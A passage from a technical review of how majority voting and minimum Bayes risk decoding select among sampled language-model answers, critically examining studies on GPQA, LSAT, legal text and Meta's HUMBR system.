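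Three samples remove nearly all the harm that voting can remove. With more samples, results on the 90 questions stop improving while results on the ten keep getting worse, and by fifteen samples the system does slightly more harm than it would without voting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, states that accuracy improves steadily with the number of votes, which is true for some mixes of questions but not for this one.

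Liu gives five mixes of questions on which a single sample is right 75% of the time. As votes are added, accuracy stays flat in the first mix, falls in the second and rises slowly in the third. In the fourth it dips and then recovers, and in the fifth it rises and then falls. Liu also proves that a test with a fixed number of samples per question can determine the accuracy of votes up to that size, but generally not of larger votes. An operator who has tested five-sample votes therefore cannot safely assume that fifteen-sample votes would do better.

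### Why the samples are independent

Many accounts blame correlated errors when voting disappoints. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that N samples are worth only

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

votes, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6 votes.

Once the question is fixed, however, the samples are independent, because the software draws each one afresh from the same probabilities. They are correlated only when we pool different questions. If we don't know which question a wrong sample came from, we should suspect that it was one of the bad questions, and so expect the next sample on that question to be wrong too. In the 100-question example, ρ is the share of the variance that lies between questions, 0.030/0.072 or about 0.42.

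Thinking in terms of correlation can mislead an operator into seeing extra samples as wasteful but harmless. At ρ = 0.42, the formula implies that any number of samples is equivalent to at most 2.4 independent votes, but in the table, extra samples raise harm from 6.6% to 10%.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which had models predict how individual people would vote, concludes that its repeated runs violate independence. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for at least 99.3% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group with the highest error, five runs were no more accurate than one. But independent runs would produce the same results if the model's chance of error were close to 0 or 1 for nearly every person.

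*Model Capability Dominates* also tested giving each voter a different problem-solving strategy so that their errors would overlap less. No change of prompt moved the score by more than about two points, whereas replacing gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b, still with eight votes, raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

### When wrong answers scatter

If a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it comes up more often than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. A single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote of five samples is right about 43% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a very large vote is right practically always. If one wrong answer came up 40% of the time instead, a large vote would practically always return that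 answer, even though a single sample would still be right 30% of the time.

The exact probability that a vote over N samples picks the right answer is the sum of the probabilities of every split in which that answer leads, as *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) sets out. The number of samples needed depends mainly on γ, the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the chance of missing the most frequent answer is at most (A−1)e^(−Nγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rougher rule that identifying the most frequent answer with 95% confidence takes up to about 4/γ² samples. By that rule, a lead of 20 percentage points calls for up to 100 samples and a lead of 5 points for up to 1,600,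 so the result of a five-sample vote may be largely due to chance.

Majority voting suits arithmetic problems because they usually have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 11.0 on SVAMP, another arithmetic set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the GSM8K scores as 56.5% for one answer and 74.4% for a vote of 40, both from PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. Voting had many errors to correct because the model missed more than four in ten problems with a single answer, and current models miss far fewer.

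### Losing on most questions while the average rises

On multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong options, errors have fewer answers to spread across. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option questions in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of one sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, yet it raised average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

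Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains are larger than the losses. In a set of ten questions with four options each, the right answer might come up 20% of the time on six questions and 55% of the time on the other four. A single sample would then be right 34% of the time on average. A large vote would get the six wrong and the four right, which raises the average to 40%.

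Majority voting over many samples can lower accuracy on a question by at most about 50 points, because a right answer that loses the vote must have come up less than half the time. Voting can raise accuracy by more than that. If the right answer wins with 30% of the samples, the gain is 70 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

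The headline percentages are weaker evidence about voting than they seem. The 64-sample votes were wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Nearly all of those questions count as losses for voting if even one sample was right. Voting will therefore appear to backfire on most of any test that a model mostly gets wrong. Llama's single answers were also barely better than guessing, which would score 0.25.

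The rise in average accuracy is also uncertain. Bahuguna fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested them on 151 of the questions, where Qwen's accuracy was 0.318 with or without voting.

### Why gates could not pick the right questions

An operator would like to vote only on questions where voting helps. Bahuguna calculated how accurate the models would be if someone who knew the right answers chose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64. The result was 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. These figures are inflated because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates that perfect choices would add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's.

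Bahuguna then tried two gates, which are rules that use a few samples, but not the correct answer, to decide how to answer a question. The agreement gate drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least six of them agreed. Otherwise, it voted over all 64 samples. This gate scored 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost exactly the same as voting on every question.

This is partly because both branches of the gate return the result of a vote. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 samples will usually have the same winner, so the gate saves samples without changing many answers. Most of the potential gain would have come from not voting on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

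Agreement among samples also cannot identify the questions a model usually gets wrong. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time produce the same level of agreement. Where at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than its accuracy on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna does not explain this failure.

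The entropy gate failed because it measured how predictable the prose was instead of how certain the model was of its answer. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The gate averaged this over each response, but only one of a response's roughly 600 tokens was the answer. Removing that token barely changed the average, from 0.2232 to 0.2237.

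Looking at the probability of the answer token alone did not solve the problem. Even when a sample disagreed with the most frequent answer to its question, the odds of the letter the model wrote over the next most likely option were typically more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already settled the answer before the model wrote the letter.

A gate could gain accuracy by skipping votes only if it could detect when the model's usual answer was wrong. A system that could detect this would do better to withhold the answer than to rely on a single sample happening to differ from the usual one.

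Giving some votes more weight than others has not helped much either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. Weighted and plain voting produced the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted answer was right only 56.3% of the time.

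Ranked voting beat plain voting in experiments by Wang, Wang and Huang, in which the model listed several answers in order of likelihood in each sample. If A ranks first in two of four samples and B and C rank first in one each, A wins a plain vote. But B may be the better choice if it ranks first or second in all four samples and A ranks last in two. With eight samples, the best of three ranked methods beat plain voting by an average of 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.0 points for a Qwen model of the same size. Those models are old and small, and ranking helps only if the right answer tends to be the runner-up when it loses.

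### Overriding a greedy answer or a vote

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-sample vote with greedy decoding, which many systems would otherwise use. Its eight tests combined two very small models (0.5 and 1 billion parameters), two levels of numerical precision and two maths sets, with 200 problems from each set. Depending on the test, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and overturned a correct one on 3% to 10.5%. The vote was more accurate in seven tests, by 1.5 to 7 percentage points. In the eighth, it corrected 8 answers and overturned 14 correct ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

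Much of this damage looks like bad luck rather than entrenchment. In 80% to 90% of the spoiled answers, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of them, the right answer was among the five samples but lost. Five samples are often too few to find these models' most frequent answer, so votes with more samples would probably undo some of the losses. Yang and colleagues expect this too, but did not test it. To save computation, they also built a gate that, like Bahuguna's agreement gate, skipped the vote on some problems, in this case 45% to 99% of them. It kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, although the lower ends of the uncertainty ranges fall between 76% and 86%.

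In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition maths problems to three open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the samples could have helped.

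Ma and Zhang then collected eight more attempts at each problem and overrode the vote if enough of the new attempts agreed on a different answer. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases.

Further reasoning from the same model overrode the vote in only 1% of cases when five of the eight extra attempts had to agree, and in none when seven had to. We would expect this if the extra attempts come from the same distribution as the first 16.

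Having the model write programs and running them worked better. With five programs in agreement, there were 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases, and with six there were 2.6 rescues and no regressions. Running a program adds a calculation that the sampled answers lacked. However, the programs rarely agreed on a different answer, and when all eight had to agree, the overrides came from only eight problems. There is also no program to run for a question about whether two drugs are safe together.

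A stronger model could correct a weaker one's votes in up to 9 of every 100 cases, but the combination was never clearly better than the stronger model alone. The weakest of the three models scored 69.6% with 16 votes, while the strongest scored 84.0% with eight. As with Chakrabarti's oracle, an operator who has the stronger model should let it answer alone.

### How far this carries over to stronger models

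The binomial formula applies to any model, but stronger models have different chances of error on each question. Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but one was unavailable from the hosting service and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering.

Althoubi avoided this problem by running open Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On a set of 500 maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51. That makes voting less likely to correct the answer to a question the model usually gets wrong. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On the maths problems the two effects roughly cancelled out,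 and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned.

The result for one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, looks far worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tested how well models check the steps of altered maths solutions, voting cut its score on one measure from 76.3% to 32.0%. The paper attributes such drops to voting reinforcing a wrong rule. If the measure is plain accuracy, that cannot be the whole explanation. A model whose samples are right 76.3% of the time must be right more than half the time on at least 52.6% of the questions, and a vote would usually get those right. In that case, the single answers and the votes must have differed in some other way, such as the decoding settings or how many answers the software could read.

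The most detailed figures for the largest models come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). The LSAT is the American law school admission test, which tests logic and reading rather than knowledge of the law. Ku took five samples per question on 1,037 questions from past tests.

| Model | First sample | Vote of five | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
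| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |

Ku considers the gains of the five large models too small to matter in practice. They look small because the models had little room to improve. GPT-5's errors fell from 28 to 10 with voting, which would be a large improvement in a system that gives advice on drugs. However, in a separate run with one answer per question, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, only 0.2 points below its score with voting. By the same comparison, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gain 0.1 points or less, and only Kimi K2 Thinking keeps its gain of 1.2 points. Voting therefore either helps these models very little or removes a substantial share of their few errors, or has an effect somewhere in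 between.

Either way, voting did little harm. The large models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 95% of the questions, so voting could change only a few answers. The small distilled model did so on 35%, and voting changed many of its answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), taking a majority vote over three samples barely changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on legal documents.

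*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that three-run votes gained 0 to 2 points when models worked as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. GPT-5 went from 79.6% to 80.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 72.2% to 72.3%. Both models still failed on a fifth or more of the tasks, so the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Of the Claude model's errors, 61% were consistent across runs, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained the most from voting.

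## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding choose an answer, and does it work?

Majority voting can only count answers that match, and it treats every mistake as equally bad. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding replaces the count with a score for each pair of answers, so it can compare whole paragraphs of advice. An operator can also set the score to penalize a dangerous mistake more than a harmless one. In most experiments, MBR decoding has chosen better answers than greedy decoding. But those experiments usually scored answers by their similarity to one another, without accounting for the harm a wrong answer would do.

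### From an impossible sum to a few samples

Let L(y′, y) be the loss from giving answer y when y′ is the correct one. The risk of an answer is its expected loss under the model's own probabilities:

R(y) = Σ p(y′|x) L(y′, y), summed over all possible answers y′

Here p(y′|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y′ to question x. MBR decoding returns the answer with the lowest risk. Many papers instead use a utility function u, the opposite of the loss. Choosing the answer with the highest expected utility gives the same result.

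No computer can run through every possible text, so, as *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) sets out, the software estimates the sum from samples. It draws N answers, y₁ to y_N, and computes for each one

û(y) = (1/N) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

In practice, minimum Bayes risk decoding scores each sampled answer against every other as though the other were correct, averages each answer's scores, and returns the answer with the highest average. The samples serve as both candidates and stand-ins for the correct answer. An operator can also use a different set for each role, for instance by scoring a few good candidates against a larger set of samples.

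Suppose three samples answer the ibuprofen question. A says to avoid it, B says it is best not to take it without asking a doctor, and C says it is fine. If the utility function scores the pair A and B at 0.9, A and C at 0.2, and B and C at 0.3, then the average score against the other two answers is 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.25 for C. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore chooses B, whereas counting identical texts would give a three-way tie.

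Majority voting is the special case in which the utility is 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. An answer's average utility is then the share of samples that agree with it. Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024) write self-consistency in this form in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) show in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that the remaining risk is 1 minus the share of the most frequent answer. If 12 of 20 samples say "No", the rule returns "No" with an estimated risk of 0.4.

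That estimate comes entirely from the model, with no check against a textbook or a doctor. If 19 of 20 samples repeat the same misconception, MBR decoding with this utility will return it and estimate its risk as 0.05.

### Where the method came from, and what theory promises

The principle comes from statistical decision theory. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) trace its use in decoding to Goel and Byrne, who applied it to speech recognition in 2000. Kumar and Byrne brought it to machine translation a few years later. In 2020 Eikema and Aziz argued that the most probable translation is often a poor one, and that a system should draw samples and compare them instead. Their work helped revive the method for neural networks.

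Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved how fast the estimate improves with more samples. They compare the selected answer with the best possible one, judging both against the answers people would give. The shortfall in expected utility is the regret. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2 WD(P_human, P_model)

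where n is the number of samples. The proof assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1, and that the software computes it by turning each text into an embedding (a list of d numbers that represents its meaning, with d at least 4) and taking the inner product of two such lists. It also assumes that swapping one reference answer for a similar one changes the utility only a little. Several leading measures of translation quality, such as COMET, don't meet the condition about embeddings.

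For large n, the part of the bound that depends on sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything at the sample sizes people use. Utility never exceeds 1, so the bound is useful only when it is below 1. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a common length, and 95% confidence, that takes about 2,850 samples, even if the model matches people perfectly.

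The last term matters more when the stakes are high. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the human one. It doesn't depend on n, so drawing more samples doesn't reduce this part of the bound. It corresponds to the systematic error that majority voting couldn't remove either. Matching the human distribution also doesn't guarantee correct answers, because people have misconceptions too.

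### When one mistake costs more than another

MBR decoding, unlike a vote, can account for how serious a mistake is. Suppose we sample five answers on whether two medicines are safe together, and four are "safe" and one is "unsafe". If we treat these shares as probabilities, the combination has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Cost of wrongly saying "safe" | Cost of wrongly saying "unsafe" | Expected loss of "safe" | Expected loss of "unsafe" | Answer chosen |
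|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | "safe" |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | "unsafe" |

In general, if wrongly answering "safe" is c times as bad as wrongly answering "unsafe", the rule chooses "unsafe" whenever more than 1/(1 + c) of the samples are "unsafe". With c = 10, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so one "unsafe" answer in five samples is enough.

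The unequal-cost rule can correct some errors that voting makes more frequent. In the earlier example, 60% of the answers to the ten bad questions were harmful. Suppose that each harmful answer wrongly calls a dangerous combination safe. A vote of five gives the harmful answer 68% of the time. The unequal-cost rule gives it only if all five samples agree on it, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). With this rule, the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one, as long as it appears in at least one sample.

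The unequal-cost rule also raises more false alarms. If a combination is safe and the model wrongly calls it unsafe in 10% of samples, a majority vote of five samples is wrong less than 1% of the time, but the unequal-cost rule is wrong 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Small samples add to the problem. If the true share of "unsafe" answers were 5%, well under the threshold, five samples would include at least one 23% of the time, whereas a large sample would usually show a share below the threshold. When a model gives the wrong answer every time, no choice of costs will help, because there is no dissenting sample to weight.

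Lowering the temperature works against this rule. If one token decides between "safe" and "unsafe", halving the temperature squares the odds, so 4 to 1 in favor of "safe" becomes 16 to 1. The share of "unsafe" answers falls from 20% to 5.9%, which is below the threshold, so over many samples the rule now chooses "safe". An operator who lowers the temperature as a precaution loses most of the minority answers that the rule needs to account for one error being worse than the other.

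*A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (2010) suggested penalising some errors more than others to make an older kind of statistical model of sequences more likely to detect rare events. Unequal penalties require someone to decide, for example, that one error is ten times as bad as another. For free text, someone also has to build a function that identifies which error an answer contains. Research on language models has mostly avoided both tasks by using a ready-made measure of similarity.

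### What a similarity score rewards

ROUGE-L, one such measure, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. "It is safe to take these together" has seven words, all of which appear in the same order in the eight-word sentence "It is not safe to take these together", so the two score 14/15, or 0.93. "Avoid combining them" gives the same warning as the second sentence but shares no words with it, so that pair scores 0. By this measure, the dangerous answer is a far better substitute for the correct one than a correct paraphrase is.

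Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, showed how much this choice matters. They sampled 30 candidates at a temperature of 0.3 from each of five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and selected among them in several ways. The table gives average changes in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark has 805 varied instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

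| Rule for choosing among 30 candidates | Change from greedy decoding, in points |
|---|---|
| MBR, with a judge model as the utility | +3.62 |
| Highest score from the same judge, without comparing answers | +1.74 |
| MBR, with BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | +1.50 |
| MBR, with ROUGE (shared words) | +1.33 |
| MBR, with similarity of embeddings | −1.42 |
| The longest candidate | −3.51 |

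The judge used for selection, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model called Prometheus, graded each candidate from 1 to 5 by comparing it with another candidate. This was more useful than grading each answer alone, even though nobody had checked that the other answer was right. The 3.62-point gain is substantial for models of that time, since the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 were 4.6 points apart.

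Wu and colleagues suspect that embeddings did badly because they capture what a text is about but miss small differences between texts on the same subject. The embedding rule also tended to pick longer answers, which the length correction penalises, and on another test it matched greedy decoding. The models are long out of date, and a win rate measures which answer a judge prefers without measuring danger separately. The gains were largest for writing tasks and smaller for reasoning tasks, perhaps because fewer of the candidate answers to reasoning tasks were good.

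Choosing by similarity has another weakness when the samples fall into distinct groups. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compare it to summarising a two-peaked distribution by its mean, which may lie between the peaks, where there are hardly any samples. In one of their examples, the prompt asks a support assistant for either steps to fix a router or a draft email to the shop. Ordinary MBR decoding picked the candidate that did a bit of both, because it resembled every sample a little.

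Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of candidate answers with known groups, such as questions and statements, and checked how often minimum Bayes risk decoding picked the answer that would have won within its own group. It did so 36% of the time with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, another learned measure. Changing the utility to give more weight to answers of the same kind raised win rates on ordinary instructions by up to 13.7 points.

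If half the samples of medical advice say a drug combination is dangerous and half say it is fine, a compromise such as "it may be safe at low doses, so check with a pharmacist" might be the best answer available, or it might be vaguer than the evidence warrants. A similarity score favours the compromise in both cases, so it can't show which one applies.

### Avoiding answers that people dispute

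A decoding rule can look at the spread of an answer's scores as well as their average. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, start from a fixed set of candidates and several satisfaction ratings for each, and replace the average rating with

V(y) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)]

where R is the rating that a random person would give answer y. The exponential makes low ratings count for much more than high ones, and a larger β makes the rule more cautious. Suppose four people rate answer A at 9, 9, 9 and 3, and all four rate answer B at 7. A has the higher average, 7.5 against 7. With β = 1, though, A's value drops to 4.4 while B's stays at 7, so DARC returns B.

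An answer's risk premium is the gap between its average rating and its value. This gap is 3.1 for A and 0 for B. An operator can cap the risk premium and exclude any candidate that exceeds the cap. Another version of the rule considers only the candidates whose value is close to the best and returns the one people disagree about least.

This tie-breaking version got the highest ratings from people. Its average rating was 8.08, compared with 7.56 for a rule that picked the answer with the highest average score, and its average over the worst tenth of prompts was 7.62, compared with 6.73. The gain was about one point on the fifth of prompts where raters had disagreed most, and 0.1 on the fifth where they had disagreed least. The higher overall average is surprising, because a cautious rule sometimes passes over the answer with the highest average score. The most likely explanation is that the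 scores used for selection were noisy, so a high average was often partly luck.

DARC defines "risk" as disagreement between raters, not harm, so a dangerously wrong answer that everybody likes has a risk premium of zero. The distinction matters even more in ordinary use, where no panel of people is available. DARC then has a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) score several rewordings of each answer, and treats a wide spread in the scores as a sign of dispute. This signal tracked human disagreement fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. But according to Zou and colleagues, the disputes it missed were often about whether the answer was valid or complete, the doubts that matter most in medicine or law.

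Too much caution can also make replies worse. Daheim and Gurevych tested two rules for choosing a reply when a situation has several plausible readings. One picks the reply whose worst case across the readings is least bad, and the other averages over the readings. The tasks were tutoring, where teachers disagree about the best approach to a pupil's mistake, and writing reviews of scientific papers. Averaging tended to do better. The worst-case rule sometimes lowered quality because it favoured generic replies, which are rarely terrible under any reading. For a question about medicines, it would often choose "please see a doctor", even if the person couldn't get to one.

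### Meta's system for legal text

The most detailed account of MBR decoding in a high-stakes business comes from Meta. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, describe a system called HUMBR, which scores each pair of candidates by

U = α × (cosine similarity of their embeddings) + (1 − α) × ROUGE-L

with α around 0.6. The embeddings are there to compare meaning and ROUGE-L to compare exact wording, which matters in legal text. The system averages each candidate's scores against all the others and selects the highest. If even that average falls below a threshold τ, it returns no answer.

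For the benchmarks, Fang and colleagues drew four candidates from each of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at a temperature of 0.7. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. Universal Self-Consistency, the main alternative, shows all the candidates to a language model and asks it to pick the most consistent one. The last row shows the result of choosing the candidate closest to the reference answer.

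| Method | TruthfulQA: true and informative | LegalBench: interpreting clauses | LegalBench: applying rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 76.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| Closest to the reference answer | 81.5% | 69.7% | 59.0% |

The rise from 69.5% to 80.3% combines the effects of a larger pool of answers and a new selection rule, because HUMBR chooses among answers from two models while the baseline is a single greedy answer. Universal Self-Consistency chooses from the same pool as HUMBR, so the 3.8-point difference between them, or about 31 questions, is better evidence for the selection rule itself.

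The comparison leaves out plain majority voting, which would have been the natural baseline on parts of LegalBench. The prompts for two of the tasks call for a one-word answer, so ROUGE-L is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. HUMBR is then nearly the same as a majority vote, except that its embeddings give partial credit to related words. The 15-point gain on interpreting clauses may therefore come more from counting answers properly than from the hybrid utility.

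Fang and colleagues call their selection on TruthfulQA near-optimal because it reached 98.5% of the score in the last row. That score is not a true upper limit, because the method in that row picks the candidate whose characters best match the reference, and a true answer that is worded differently could lose. On interpreting clauses, the last row requires an exact match of labels, so its score is a true upper limit, and HUMBR falls 15.5 points short of it. The gap comes from questions where at least one of the eight candidates was right but the consensus was wrong.

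### Thirty wins to seven

Meta then used HUMBR to turn regulations into specifications for its engineers. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) each write a draft at four temperatures (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), for 16 candidates in total. The system picks one if its average score is at least 0.8. A legal expert then reviews and corrects the draft, and has the final say before it is used.

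Two legal experts compared the drafts blind with ones that lawyers had written without AI. HUMBR's draft won 30 times and lost 7. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate is about 66% to 91%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. HUMBR also beat Universal Self-Consistency by 17 to 2. However, Fang and colleagues kept only the cases on which both experts agreed. This makes the individual verdicts more trustworthy, but it removes the close calls, so the win rate could be higher than it would be across all cases.

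The evaluation also recorded what was wrong with the drafts.

| Verdict | Human drafts | HUMBR drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Misses key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |
| Too long | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Adds complexity | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Other | 8.3% | 11.0% |

By far the biggest difference is in missing sections, and a footnote in the paper largely explains it. Lawyers normally define a term once per document, while HUMBR repeated its definitions in each section. The experts saw only short extracts, so a draft that relied on a definition elsewhere looked incomplete. If we leave out the drafts marked as missing sections, 39% of the remaining human drafts had no failures, against 45% of HUMBR's. If all the human drafts marked as missing sections had been sound in context, the human figure would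 be 56%, and the lawyers would be ahead. The same problem probably affected the 30 wins, since the experts judged extracts there too.

Contradicting the source is the most serious error in the table, and HUMBR did it about half as often as the lawyers. But the percentages are consistent with only 3 contradictions in 119 verdicts on HUMBR and 9 in 193 on the lawyers, so the difference could easily be chance.

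Uncited references, by contrast, doubled. Fang and colleagues say that these were often figures the model had calculated from the text, and that such errors are less serious than omissions. That depends on the figure, since an engineer could build a confidently stated but miscalculated deadline into a product. If several models make the same miscalculation, MBR decoding will not filter it out.

The benchmark results don't test the threshold, because the researchers switched it off for those runs to make every method answer every question. The threshold has a weakness that follows from its formula. Suppose eight of the 16 drafts read "It is safe to take these together" and eight read "It is not safe to take these together". Even if the embedding model gave these two sentences a similarity of only 0.5, each draft would average 0.81 with α at 0.65, the value Meta used. The system would pass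 one of them on as a consensus despite the even split.

### How small is the chance of a confident error?

Fang and colleagues also calculate the chance that HUMBR confidently returns a false answer. Samples from one model tend to be wrong together, so they give each model an error rate that varies from question to question. In their example, four models produce four samples each, the average error rate is 10%, and the correlation between samples from one model is 0.5. The system fails if at least 70% of the samples are wrong, which means at least 12 of the 16.

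The probabilities of all such outcomes add up to about 2 in 10,000, close to the paper's figure of 1 in 10,000. If all 16 samples were independent, the total would be roughly one in a billion, so the paper is right to include the correlation within each model. The calculation is also cautious in one way, because it assumes that all the wrong answers agree with one another.

The paper also gives a simpler formula for deciding how many samples to draw:

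P(fail) ≤ exp(−2 N_eff (τ − μ)²), with N_eff = KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Here K is the number of models, M the number of samples from each, μ the average error rate and ρ the correlation. In the worked case N_eff is 16/2.5, or 6.4, and the bound is exp(−4.6), or about 1 in 100, which is about fifty times the exact sum. Drawing more samples from the same four models can't lower the bound below about 3 in 1,000, because N_eff never exceeds K/ρ, which is 8. Meta would need at least seven models to guarantee a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by this formula. Its choice of four therefore depends on the exact sum and its assumptions.

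The most doubtful assumption is that the models make mistakes independently. The calculation multiplies the four models' probabilities, which is valid only if one model's error on a question doesn't change the probability that another model gets it wrong. If all four models had learned the same misconception about one question in a hundred, those questions alone would produce a failure rate of about 1%, fifty times the calculated figure.

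Measurements suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of such questions, although neither company has said that the models are related. Pairs of models made more similar errors when both were accurate or when they shared characteristics.

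*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that loss reflects weaker models outvoting stronger ones, which would have been much harder if the weaker models' errors had been scattered across different options.

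*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports similar evidence for GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on hard science questions. The models gave some of the same wrong answers, and each model's samples showed high agreement on those answers. The comparison covers only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so this evidence adds little on its own.

The proof that HUMBR approaches the truth relies on the related assumption that correct answers cluster and false ones scatter. Where this holds, the most central answer is the right one. HUMBR did well on TruthfulQA, a fairly demanding test of this assumption because its questions invite errors that many people share. But majority voting depends on the same assumption, which fails for many questions.

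### Several versions of a model

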